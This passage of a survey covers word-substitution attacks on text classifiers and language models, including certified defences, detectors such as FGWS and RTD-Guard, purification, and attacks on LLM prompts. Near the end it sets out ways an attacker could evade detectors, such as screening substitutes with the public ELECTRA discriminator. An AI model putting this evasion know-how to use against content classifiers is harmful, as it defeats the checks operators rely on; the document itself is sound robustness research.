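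The size of a gain also depends on the baseline, so improvements from different papers are not comparable. Under PWWS, the undefended bidirectional LSTM still classified 27.3% of IMDB reviews correctly in this test, but only 1.8% in the synonym-encoding paper and 0.2% in Bouri and Saoud's.

### Interval bounds

All of these results come from attacks that failed, and a stronger search might have succeeded. A certificate rules out the possibility that any allowed substitution changes the model's prediction. Nobody can run the model on every allowed text, so a certifying method has to calculate limits on the model's output across all of them.

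Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues applied to word substitution, works with ranges instead of single numbers. For each position in the text, it takes the vectors of the original word and its candidates and records the lowest and highest value of every coordinate. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit of the network could take. The lowest value of a weighted sum uses the lowest value of each input that has a positive weight and the highest value of each input that has a negative weight.

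In the invented example from the discussion of gradients, "dull" is at (1.0, 1.0), "boring" at (1.2, 0.5) and "flat" at (1.6, 1.1). If an attacker may replace "dull" with either of the other words, the first coordinate lies between 1.0 and 1.6 and the second between 0.5 and 1.1. The network in this example has one hidden unit, which subtracts the second coordinate from the first and changes negative results to zero. The score for "negative" exceeds the score for "positive" by 1.0 minus the unit's output.

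| Input | Hidden unit | Lead of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0 | 1.0 |
| boring | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| flat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole range | 0 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

All three words give the right label, so the classifier is robust here, but the method cannot certify it because the lowest possible lead is −0.1. This lead occurs at the point (1.6, 0.5), which combines the first coordinate of "flat" with the second of "boring" and is not the vector of any word. If training raised the constant from 1.0 to 1.2, the lowest lead would be 0.1 and the method could certify the classifier.

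Each layer can loosen the limits further, so developers train the network to do well on the worst case that the intervals allow. This tightens the limits but lowers accuracy. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, interval training reduced the clean accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB from 89.7% to 81.7%, and that of a bidirectional LSTM from 89.1% to 77.6%. One round of training took nearly five minutes for the LSTM and five seconds for the convolutional network.

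The method also needs one vector per word, so it does not suit models whose inputs are letters or pieces of words. For large pretrained models like BERT, the intervals become too wide to be useful.

### SAFER: certifying by majority vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) presents a method that works with any classifier and doesn't need access to the network's internals. It makes many random versions of a text, replacing each word with a random member of that word's "perturbation set", and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. This technique, called randomised smoothing, comes from image recognition.

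The certificate depends on how much synonyms' perturbation sets overlap. Suppose "dull" and "boring" have sets of 100 words each and share 99 of them. A text with "dull" and the same text with "boring" then produce the same random versions, except when the draw picks the one word in each set that the other lacks. Swapping the two words can therefore change the share of votes for a label by at most 1 percentage point.

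For a whole text, let q be the smallest overlap between a word's set and the set of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set. Multiplying the q values of all the words that the attacker may replace gives the overlap for the text, and

Q = 1 − product of the q values

is the most that any combination of substitutions can change a label's share of the votes. In the worst case, the correct label loses Q and its closest rival gains Q. The prediction is therefore safe if

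share for the correct label − share for the runner-up > 2Q

If a sentence has three replaceable words with overlaps of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, their product is 0.912 and Q = 1 − 0.912 = 0.088. The certificate holds if the lead is greater than 2Q, or 0.176. If 96% of the random versions get the label "negative" and 4% get "positive", the lead of 0.92 is well above that threshold, while a lead of 0.10 would be too small. In a long review with 100 replaceable words, an overlap of 0.99 for each word would give Q = 0.63. The lead would then have to exceed 1.26, which is impossible because it cannot be greater than 1, so certifying such a review requires overlaps even closer to 1.

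Ye and colleagues get such overlaps by making the perturbation sets much larger than the synonym sets. Words count as synonyms if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors with some further processing. The perturbation set of a word holds the K most similar words that a chain of synonyms connects to it. If a chain connects fewer than K words in all, they share one set and their overlap is exactly 1. The choice of K is a compromise, as these results for a convolutional network on IMDB show:

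| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
| Certified accuracy (%) | 65.6 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 65.1 |

With small sets, the overlaps are too low to certify many texts, while with very large sets, the random versions differ so much from the original that the vote is often wrong. To help the classifier handle these versions, Ye and colleagues train it on randomly altered texts, much as Wang and Wang do.

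The method can only sample the possible versions, so it doesn't know the exact vote shares and runs a statistical test at a chosen level, such as 1%. If a text does not meet the condition above, the test will wrongly certify it at most 1% of the time. No allowed substitution can change the majority if the certificate is correct, but an attacker might succeed easily if sampling error has produced a false one. The 1% is therefore not an attacker's chance of success on a certified text.

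When an attacker could replace every word, SAFER certified 81.16% of IMDB reviews for a convolutional network. Ye and colleagues report 79.74% for the interval method of Jia and colleagues and 78.74% for a similar one by Huang and colleagues. On a set of Amazon texts, the three methods certified 24.92%, 14.00% and 12.36%, respectively. SAFER's larger advantage is that it also works on BERT, where it certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. However, each prediction requires many runs of the classifier.

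### Growth bounds

A cheaper approach limits how fast the model's output can change. In Bouri and Saoud's method, a Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) holds one number for each pair of an input coordinate j and an output i, and that number is at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the allowed range of inputs. If a substitution changes coordinate j by δ_j, then

change in output i ≤ Σ M_ij × |δ_j|

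Suppose the output's slope is at most 0.5 along one coordinate and 0.2 along the other. If changing "dull" to "flat" moves the coordinates by 0.6 and 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32. During training, the method adds the sum of all the bounds to the loss, which pushes the model towards gentler slopes.

The attacks ran on 1,000 random test texts from each dataset. On IMDB, a convolutional network trained this way had an accuracy of 90.2% on clean text, 76.3% under PWWS and 84.3% under the particle swarm attack. For the bidirectional LSTM, the figures were 89.6%, 76.8% and 84.3%. On Yahoo! Answers, accuracy under attack was between 66.1% and 68.6%. The method helped S4, a newer type of sequence model, much less, leaving it with 49.4% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS.

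Under the particle swarm attack, the LSTM's accuracy is 84.3%, 16.7 points above the interval method's 67.6%. Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", but it was measured under that attack. The inequality could in principle certify individual texts, but they do not count how many it certifies. For LSTMs, the matrix covers only the last step in each direction, so it does not limit how an earlier substitution changes the running summary that reaches that step. For BERT, the method trains layers on top of a frozen BERT, and the matrix does not cover the changes inside BERT.

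Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their formula for the largest possible change keeps the whole GBM sum and adds a second term that is never negative:

change in output i ≤ Σ M_ij × |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_ijk × |δ_j| × |δ_k|

The first sum is already a valid limit, so the longer formula cannot give a tighter one for the same model, although the paper claims tighter certification. Any benefit of the longer formula has to come from its effect on training.

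Bouri and colleagues' headline result is 90.7% "certified" accuracy for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 points above GBM. This too is accuracy under the particle swarm attack, measured only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy is 63.3%, so its after-attack accuracy over all texts is about 0.907 × 63.3% = 57.4%. The GBM figure of 67.3% is copied unchanged from the earlier paper, which sampled test texts at random and apparently included those the model got wrong. If so, the new method does worse than GBM here and, after the same conversion, in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and attack.

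### Which synonyms the guarantee covers

The table shows certified accuracy on IMDB beside accuracy under attack. The certified figures and SAFER's clean accuracy for the convolutional network come from Ye and colleagues. The other figures come from Bouri and Saoud, except for the S-GBT row, which converts a result from Bouri and colleagues into a figure for all texts. Text-CRS is a later smoothing method by Zhang and colleagues (2024). A dash means these papers give no figure.

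| Defence and model | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, BERT | 92.1 | – | 10.3 (TextFooler) |
| Interval bounds, convolutional | 81.7 | 79.7 | 75.9 (PWWS) |
| SAFER, convolutional | 88.1 | 81.2 | – |
| SAFER, BERT | 93.5 | 87.4 | 9.5 (TextFooler) |
| Text-CRS, BERT | 91.5 | – | 84.4 (TextFooler) |
| GBM, convolutional | 90.2 | – | 76.3 (PWWS) |
| GBM, BERT | 92.1 | – | 90.6 (TextFooler) |
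| S-GBT, convolutional | 79.4 | – | 63.8 (PWWS) |

Certified accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy under attack for the same model, texts and synonyms, yet it is higher in both rows that give two figures. The difference is small for interval bounds, and separate implementations could explain it, but it is 78 points for SAFER on BERT.

The most likely explanation is that TextFooler used words outside SAFER's synonym table. SAFER's guarantee covers neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler's minimum is 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the version. The certificate no longer applies if even one substitute comes from outside the table. TextFooler may also have attacked the underlying classifier instead of the vote, since Bouri and Saoud do not specify which. In either case, the "87% certified" figure did not mean that the model was protected against TextFooler.

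Defences without certificates can depend on the synonym table in the same way. ASCC trains a model on weighted averages of each word's vector and those of its synonyms. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, a bidirectional LSTM with this defence kept 74.2% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS, but BERT with the same defence kept only 19.4% under TextFooler with its default settings. The models also differ, so the synonyms may not explain the whole gap.

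Widening the table can make the model worse. If the table lists "bad" as a synonym of "good", a sentiment model must give a review the same label when one word replaces the other in order to be certified. A table limited to very close synonyms can produce high certified accuracy while leaving many ordinary paraphrases uncovered. Because a certificate covers only the substitutions in the table, people still have to judge whether the table is right. A developer should publish the table with the certified accuracy, have readers rate a sample of its word pairs in context, and run at least one attack that takes its words from another source.

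Ye and colleagues mention a crude way to cover unlisted words by adding the unknown-word marker to every synonym set. But if the attacker may replace every word, the allowed texts would include one made up entirely of these markers. A positive and a negative review of the same length could both be turned into that text, and no classifier could label it correctly for both. The method can therefore work only if the number of replacements is limited. SAFER's formula allows for such a limit by multiplying only the lowest overlaps, up to the permitted number of replacements.

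## Detecting and repairing altered inputs

A defence can also leave the classifier unchanged and instead check or rewrite its input. A detector flags texts that look altered, while purification rewrites every text before classification to try to undo any attack. A detector's detection rate is the share of altered texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered texts it flags.

### What a substitution leaves behind

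Attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often the replaced words and their replacements occurred in the training data of RoBERTa classifiers. On IMDB, the words that the PWWS attack replaced typically occurred about 990 times and their replacements about 80 times. On SST-2, the figures were about 120 and 18. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average logarithms in the paper.) Some replacements never occurred in the training data, but the gap remains when they are excluded.

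Substitution also produces odd word sequences. In one IMDB review, PWWS changed "it s good fun" to "it s undecomposed fun".

After a successful attack, the prediction depends on a few replaced words. Because most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, removing one replacement can restore the correct label.

### Swapping rare words for common ones

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), the method of Mozes and colleagues, works as follows:

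1. Select every word in the text X that occurs less often in the training data than a threshold δ.
2. Collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in GloVe vectors (6 neighbours for IMDB, 8 for SST-2).
3. Replace the word with the most frequent of these candidates, if that candidate is more frequent than the word itself. Call the result X′.
4. Query the classifier with both texts. If y is the label it gave X, flag X when F_y(X) − F_y(X′) > γ.

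"Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples" describes a detector that replaces words rarer than a frequency threshold δ with more common words of similar meaning. It flags a text as altered if the replacements lower the classifier's confidence in its original prediction by more than a threshold γ. The paper sets γ so that the detector flags at most 10% of unaltered validation texts, and tunes δ on texts altered by a simple attack.

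The method can be followed on a very short SST-2 review, "first good then bothersome". RoBERTa classified it as negative with 74.5% confidence. The genetic attack changed "bothersome" to "galling", and the model answered "positive" with 88.7% confidence. FGWS replaced "galling" with the more common "annoying", which gave "negative" with 91.3%. With two labels, that leaves 8.7% for "positive", so

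F_y(X) − F_y(X′) = 0.887 − 0.087 = 0.800

and any γ below 0.8 flags the text. The replacement also repaired the prediction.

The same rule can damage unattacked text, for example by replacing names, which are often rare and have no synonyms. One unaltered SST-2 review mentions "a tony hawk skating video" set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS replaced "tony hawk" with "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" with "new sea music". The classifier's confidence in the "negative" label fell from 83.6% to 34.3%, so FGWS wrongly flagged the review as an attack.

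FGWS also misses replacements that are common words. In another review, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", and the prediction flipped. FGWS left the text unchanged. "Ancient" is rarer than "old" in the training data, with about 160 occurrences compared with about 3,100, but it was evidently still above the frequency threshold.

### Measuring the reaction to each missing word

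Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, replace each word in turn with the unknown-word marker, much as PWWS does when it measures saliency. If y is the label the classifier gives the full text, the reaction score of word w is

R(w) = F_y(X∖w) − max F_z(X∖w) over all other labels z

where F stands for the scores before the softmax. A negative R(w) means that removing w changes the label.

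One example is an IMDB review containing "absolutely the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The classifier labels it negative, with a lead of 6.89 over positive. Removing "worst" reduces the lead to 3.43 but doesn't change the label. When an attack replaces "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", the label becomes positive with a lead of 4.02. Removing either substitute restores the correct label, with negative leading by 3.64 without "tough" and by 2.75 without "silly".

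The decision rule is a trained classifier. Mosca and colleagues sort the scores of all words in a text and give the list to 29 small decision trees, which they trained on 3,000 texts, half of them altered by PWWS. The detector transferred well to other attacks. After training on PWWS examples from IMDB, it detected 97.3% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 96.3% of those altered by BAE.

The detector did poorly on the short sentences of MR. Its detection rates there were 82% to 90%, but its F1 scores (which combine precision and detection rate) were only 68.5 to 74.1. If the test set was balanced, it flagged more than a third of the unaltered sentences. A single word often decides the label of a short sentence, even an unaltered one.

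*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) masks the most important words, measures how far the text's vector representation shifts, and feeds the pattern of shifts to a small recurrent network.

### Estimating the density of the classifier's features

A classifier like BERT turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers, called features, and uses them to assign a label. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) model where the features of ordinary texts lie and flag texts whose features fall outside those regions.

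For each label y, they estimate the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features of training texts. The density at a new text's features z is then proportional to

exp(−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

using the μ and Σ of the label that the classifier predicts. The detector flags the text if the density is below a threshold.

Robust density estimation (RDE) first reduces the classifier's features from 768 dimensions to 100, because the estimate of the covariance Σ is unstable in 768 dimensions. It then computes Σ and the mean μ from the most tightly grouped half or so of the training texts, since a few outliers would otherwise distort both. RDE needs no altered texts or extra queries, but it does need access to the classifier's internal features.

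### RTD-Guard

ELECTRA is a language model whose training involves two networks. A generator fills masked positions, usually 15% of the text, with plausible words, and a discriminator learns to tell which words in the result are replacements. This is replaced-token detection (RTD). *RTD-Guard* uses the finished discriminator, without further training, to look for an attacker's substitutions:

1. Run the discriminator once to get a probability for each token that it is a replacement.
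2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. Query the classifier with the original input and with the masked version.
4. Square the change in confidence in the originally predicted label, and flag the text if the result exceeds a threshold. The default is 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

One AG's News item reports that a phishing e-mail targeted a police force's "fraud squad chief". An attack changed this to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's prediction changed from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. The discriminator flagged the substituted words and an unaltered "chief" elsewhere in the item. After masking, the classifier was 96% confident in science and technology, so its confidence in world news was at most 4%. The score is therefore at least (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25, well above 0.09.

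Squaring also removes the sign of the change in confidence, so RTD-Guard can flag a text when masking makes the classifier more certain of its original prediction. If confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.95, for example, the score is 0.12 and RTD-Guard flags the text.

GradMask, another detector, masks the words with the largest gradients, which are the ones that matter most to the prediction. In an unaltered review, these are often the words that express the opinion, so masking more of them causes more false alarms. RTD-Guard's discriminator instead flags words that fit their context badly, which in ordinary text tend to be names and rare terms. In the experiments, RTD-Guard's performance held steady or improved as the number of masked tokens grew, while GradMask's got worse.

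### Detection rates and costs

The table shows the percentage of altered texts from attacks on BERT that each detector found at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The "Perplexity" detector flags texts to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability. The SST-2 figures come from Yoo and colleagues and the rest from *RTD-Guard*, which used the same collection of altered texts but left out SST-2.

| Dataset and attack | Perplexity | FGWS | Density | Reaction scores | RTD-Guard |
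|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, TextFooler | 69.5 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| AG's News, PWWS | 66.2 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| AG's News, BAE | 23.0 | 65.0 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 98.1 |
| AG's News, TFAdjusted | 31.4 | 64.1 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 100 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 43.9 | 84.6 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 33.3 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 98.1 |
| IMDB, BAE | 23.7 | 62.1 | 93.1 | 95.9 | 98.0 |
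| IMDB, TFAdjusted | 24.6 | 72.6 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 96.3 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 39.8 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Yelp, PWWS | 37.6 | 88.9 | 83.8 | 94.5 | 97.6 |
| Yelp, BAE | 17.8 | 62.4 | 90.4 | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| Yelp, TFAdjusted | 13.9 | 79.7 | 92.1 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 31.7 | 60.8 | 66.1 | – | – |
| SST-2, PWWS | 29.2 | 79.9 | 54.3 | – | – |
| SST-2, BAE | 22.2 | 34.7 | 48.0 | – | – |

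RTD-Guard has the highest rate, or shares it, in 11 of the 12 combinations it covers, but its lead over density estimation is less certain than it looks. On Yelp, Yoo and colleagues report rates for density estimation of 97.9%, 92.7%, 97.1% and 99.8% for the four attacks, all higher than the rates in the table. Compared with their figures for all three datasets, RTD-Guard is clearly ahead on PWWS, by 5 to 10 points. On the other attacks, it leads by at most about 4 points or falls behind.

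Leaving out SST-2 also matters because the other detectors do much worse on it. Its sentences have a median length of 16 words, so masking five tokens would remove nearly a third of a typical sentence and could easily change the prediction for an unaltered text.

TFAdjusted's strict similarity limits did not make its texts harder for the density detector or RTD-Guard to find. This may be because neither detector relies only on poor synonyms, but it may also be because of which texts were attacked successfully. TFAdjusted succeeded on only 11% of IMDB reviews and 5% of news items, probably ones that the classifier had barely classified correctly, and a detector might flag such texts even before the attack. In the benchmark's main test, the altered and unaltered texts come from different originals. Comparing each altered text with its own original would show whether the detector responds to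 the substitution.

The detectors also differ in what they require. The times below are for 2,444 news items, on which the classifier alone took 8.9 seconds.

| Detector | Extra queries per text | Other requirements | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 1 | Word counts from the training data, altered texts for tuning | 78.3 |
| Density | 0 | The classifier's features and training texts | 63.9 |
| Reaction scores | 1 per word | Altered texts for training | 384.1 |
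| RTD-Guard | 1 | An RTD discriminator for the language of the text | 35.3 |

RTD-Guard is the fastest of the four, but it still makes classification take about four times as long. A smaller discriminator reduces the time to 28.8 seconds, but it finds 90.9% of BAE's news items instead of 98.1%.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of these tests use equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. In ordinary use, altered texts are probably much rarer, and false alarms can then outnumber real ones. Suppose a detector finds 95% of altered texts, has a false-alarm rate of 5% and checks 10,000 texts:

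| Share of altered texts | Altered texts flagged | Unaltered texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9 or 10 | about 500 | 2% |

If one text in a hundred is altered, five out of six flagged texts are unaltered. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of altered texts among those flagged to 49% if the detection rate stayed at 95%, but the detection rate usually falls. At false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS detected 33.6% to 90.0% of altered IMDB reviews and 31.7% to 67.2% of altered SST-2 sentences, depending on the rate and the attack.

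Yoo and colleagues measured this effect with TFAdjusted, an attack that seldom succeeds and so produces few altered texts. On IMDB, with roughly one altered text to nine unaltered ones, the density detector still found 98.8% of the altered reviews, but its F1 score fell from 95.0 to 73.7, which implies that about four in ten flagged reviews were unaltered. On AG's News, where successful attacks were rarer still, F1 was 47.4, which implies that about seven in ten flagged texts were unaltered.

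They suggest discarding flagged texts when the aim is to learn what customers think, since an attacker's review is useless for that even if the classifier labels it correctly. A false alarm then removes a genuine opinion. If the detector is more likely to flag texts containing rare words, as FGWS is, the discarded reviews will not be a random sample.

Most detection tests leave out altered texts that don't fool the classifier, though an altered review still misrepresents customers when the attack fails. When Yoo and colleagues included such texts, detection dropped sharply for BAE and TFAdjusted. Some of these texts were almost identical to the originals, so it is hard to say how many a detector should find.

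### Repairing the text before classification

DISP, an earlier system that Mozes and colleagues compare with theirs, uses one BERT-based network to locate suspect words and another to restore them. FGWS can serve the same purpose if the classifier's answer for X′ replaces its answer for X. These are the accuracies of RoBERTa, in percent:

| Dataset and attack | After the attack | After DISP | After FGWS |
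|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic | 47.7 | 74.1 | 80.6 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 41.0 | 68.7 | 75.4 |
| SST-2, genetic | 40.8 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

Applying FGWS to every unaltered text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

A repair can restore the correct label without restoring the original text. In the review with the "ancient killings", DISP left "ancient" alone but changed "not a repulsive film" to "not a good film". The classifier returned to the correct label, "negative", with 99.5% confidence, because the repair had reversed the meaning of a phrase the attack had not altered.

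A defense that masks words at random doesn't need to find the altered ones. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, make several copies of each text, mask random words or insert extra masks in each copy, and use BERT to fill the masks. They average the classifier's confidence over the copies. Some copies will lose the harmful replacement, though others will lose words needed for correct classification. The same network fills the masks and classifies the text, and its training includes small gradient-based changes to the word vectors.

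The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. The numbers after the attacks are the maximum lengths of the candidate lists.

| Dataset and model | No attack | TextFooler, 12 | BERT-Attack, 12 | TextFooler, 50 | BERT-Attack, 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 94.1 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| IMDB, purified | 93.0 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 51.0 | 44.5 |
| AG's News, ordinary | 92.0 | 32.8 | 34.3 | 19.4 | 14.1 |
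| AG's News, purified | 90.6 | 61.5 | 49.7 | 34.9 | 22.5 |

Purification hardly affected clean accuracy and helped a great deal on IMDB. The gradient-based training explains little of this improvement, since a BERT trained in a similar way but without purification reached only 30.2% accuracy against TextFooler with 12 candidates. The gains on AG's News were much smaller. The longer candidate lists, which also allowed looser synonyms, lowered the purified model's accuracy by 27 to 32 points. The paper's figures for an undefended RoBERTa are less useful because each of the five is the same for both datasets, probably through a copying mistake.

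*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) masks 30% of the tokens in each copy of the input, then uses one network to fill them in and another to classify the result. Gietz and Kalita also compare ways of pooling the results across copies. In their two-label example, five copies give the first label confidences of 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16. Averaging these gives 0.726, while majority voting gives 0.80 because four of the five copies favor that label. They report accuracies under attack up to 25% higher than earlier work, though their IMDB test used only 100 reviews.

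Voting over five copies also limits the pooled score to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a replacement that slightly weakens the correct label often leaves the score unchanged. As with random substitution, some of the gain may therefore disappear against repeated queries or a label-only attack. Voting also requires a lot of computation, since the defender must refill and classify every copy for each prediction.

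*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) uses votes for detection instead, with random synonyms in place of masks.

### Attackers who know the defence

All the detection rates in the table are for attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), which tests classifiers of harmful posts, argues for a stricter standard based on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works.

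Yoo and colleagues tested their density detector this way. Texts near the boundary between two labels look unusual, so their adaptive attacker keeps replacing words until the classifier is at least 90% confident in the wrong label. The table shows the AUC on IMDB, which is the chance that a detector rates a random altered text as more suspicious than a random unaltered one (guessing would give 50%).

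| Attack and target | Density, ordinary attack | Density, adaptive attack | FGWS, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 97.7 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 98.6 | 92.9 | 90.5 |
| PWWS, BERT | 95.2 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 97.2 | 92.0 | 95.3 |

The density detector lost 3 to 6 points of AUC, while FGWS improved slightly because the attacker had to replace more words. AUC covers all false-alarm rates, so these figures do not measure how many more texts would escape detection at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%. Retraining the classifier briefly on 80 ordinary altered texts recovered part of the loss.

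In a further test, a stronger attacker kept substituting words until the classifier was almost certain of the wrong label. The resulting texts evaded the density detector, but they had more grammatical errors, were less fluent and kept less of the original meaning. Even this attacker did not search directly for texts with a high density, though someone with full access to the model could.

The obvious way to evade FGWS is to use only common words as replacements. Mozes and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, allowing only replacements about as frequent as the original words. This substantially weakened the attacks because they had fewer candidates to choose from, but the paper doesn't report how many of the remaining successful attacks FGWS detected. Results for BAE provide partial evidence, because its language model tends to propose words that are common in context. FGWS detected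 only 62% to 65% of BAE's texts on the three longer datasets and 35% on SST-2.

Mosca and colleagues call adaptive attacks a priority for future work. An attacker could try to defeat their detector by spreading the effect over many replacements, so that removing any single one leaves the wrong label in place. The *RTD-Guard* paper reports no test against an attacker who knows the detector. In its threat model, the attacker can only query the classifier. But ELECTRA's discriminator is public, so an attacker could run it on every candidate text and reject words it marks as replacements, without querying the target. An attacker could also make so many replacements that masking five tokens does not restore the label.

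A tester can attack a classifier and its detector together by counting an altered text as a success only if the classifier gets it wrong and the detector does not flag it. Multiplying published rates estimates the success only of an attacker who stops at the first wrong label and never checks for a detector. For example, TextFooler fooled BERT on 81% of AG's News items, and RTD-Guard found 97.5% of TextFooler's successes, so such an attacker would go undetected with a wrong label on about 2% of items.

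## Running word substitution against large language models

Developers often use a large language model as a classifier without training it for the task. They write an instruction, or prompt, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", add the review, and read the label from the model's answer. A tester can therefore alter either the instruction or the text being classified. Many prompts also contain a few solved examples, and *Robustness Over Time* (2023) also includes altered text in these examples in its tests of successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

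Anyone who runs an open model can compute the confidence scores that TextFooler and most other attacks need, but a commercial service may return only text. In that case, the tester can use a label-only search, or repeat each query many times and use the share of "negative" answers as a score. Repetition is expensive because the tester needs about 290 calls for each version of the text to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level.

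Answers can also change between runs, because a language model usually draws each word at random from its predictions. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at 0 the model takes the most probable word. Even then, a commercial service may answer differently after its provider updates the model or the software. When a language model gives a wrong label after an attack, the altered words may not be the cause, because the model might have given the original text the same label on another run. This problem doesn't arise with an ordinary BERT classifier, where a wrong label after an attack is an effect of the altered words.

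### Altering the instruction

One instruction is usually reused for thousands of texts, so a damaging word in it can affect the results for all of them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted seven attacks to search for such words in *PromptRobust*. They first called their benchmark PromptBench, which is now also the name of a general evaluation library (*PromptBench*, 2023). The library includes the same seven attacks, so a "PromptBench result" may come from either the benchmark or the library.

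They measure damage over a whole dataset with the performance drop rate:

drop rate = 1 − (score with the altered instruction) / (score with the original)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the drop rate is 33%. This figure is not comparable to an attack success rate, although the formulas look alike. An attack on inputs finds a separate alteration for each text, while a single altered instruction has to work on all of them. Any errors the altered instruction corrects also offset the ones it causes.

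TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words in the instruction, while TextBugger and DeepWordBug misspell them. CheckList appends random strings, and StressTest appends phrases such as "and true is true". For the seventh attack, Zhu and colleagues wrote instructions in six other languages and translated them into English. These are the average drop rates in percent:

| Attack | SST-2 | MultiNLI | Mathematics | All 13 datasets |
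|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 35 | 32 | 49 | 31 |
| BERT-Attack | 34 | 34 | 42 | 33 |
| TextBugger | 25 | 32 | 18 | 21 |
| DeepWordBug | 18 | 18 | 14 | 17 |
| Translation | 28 | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| CheckList | 22 | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| StressTest | 15 | 10 | 13 | 11 |

Word substitution reduced performance the most. The paper's introduction gives an average drop of 39% for word-level attacks, but its results section gives 33%. Losses varied widely between models. Across all attacks, Vicuna-13B lost 69% of its performance, Llama2-13B-chat 51%, ChatGPT 18%, Flan-T5-large 13%, and UL2 and GPT-4 8% each. Three other models performed too poorly with unaltered instructions to be worth attacking.

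GPT-4's 8% performance drop is weak evidence of robustness because the model wasn't attacked directly. Finding one altered instruction took about 100 passes through the dataset, or some 87,000 calls for the 872 SST-2 sentences, which Zhu and colleagues judged too expensive with GPT-4. They instead tested it with instructions they had built against ChatGPT, and such instructions transferred poorly between models. Those from BERT-Attack lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by only 5% and UL2's by 8%. Some instructions built against one model even improved another's results.

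Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%. Among Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the larger ones were usually more robust. The fine-tuned chat versions were generally more robust than the base versions.

Zhu and colleagues want their altered instructions to imitate the slips and word choices of ordinary users, and at least 85% of the participants in their human study found them acceptable. But the attack searches through many wordings and returns one of the worst, so the drop rates overstate how much performance would drop if a user casually chose a synonym. The choice of starting prompts adds to the overstatement, because they attacked the three best-performing prompts out of ten for each type, and part of those prompts' lead can be luck that disappears with any rewording.

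Small samples make such luck more likely. WNLI, one of the datasets, contributed only 71 sentence pairs, so each pair changed accuracy on it by 1.4 percentage points. Testing the selected instruction on new pairs would show how much of its effect remains.

### Test sets built against older models

A fixed set of adversarial texts avoids the cost of a new search for every model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, made such a set, AdvGLUE, from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. For the word-level part, they attacked BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and then filtered the results:

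1. Keep a text only if it also fools the two models that the attack did not target.
2. Discard it if more than 15% of the words changed.
3. Have five people label it, and keep it only if at least four agree on a label and this is the original one.

These are the success rates in percent before and after filtering, averaged over the three models:

| Attack | SST-2, before | SST-2, after | MultiNLI, before | MultiNLI, after |
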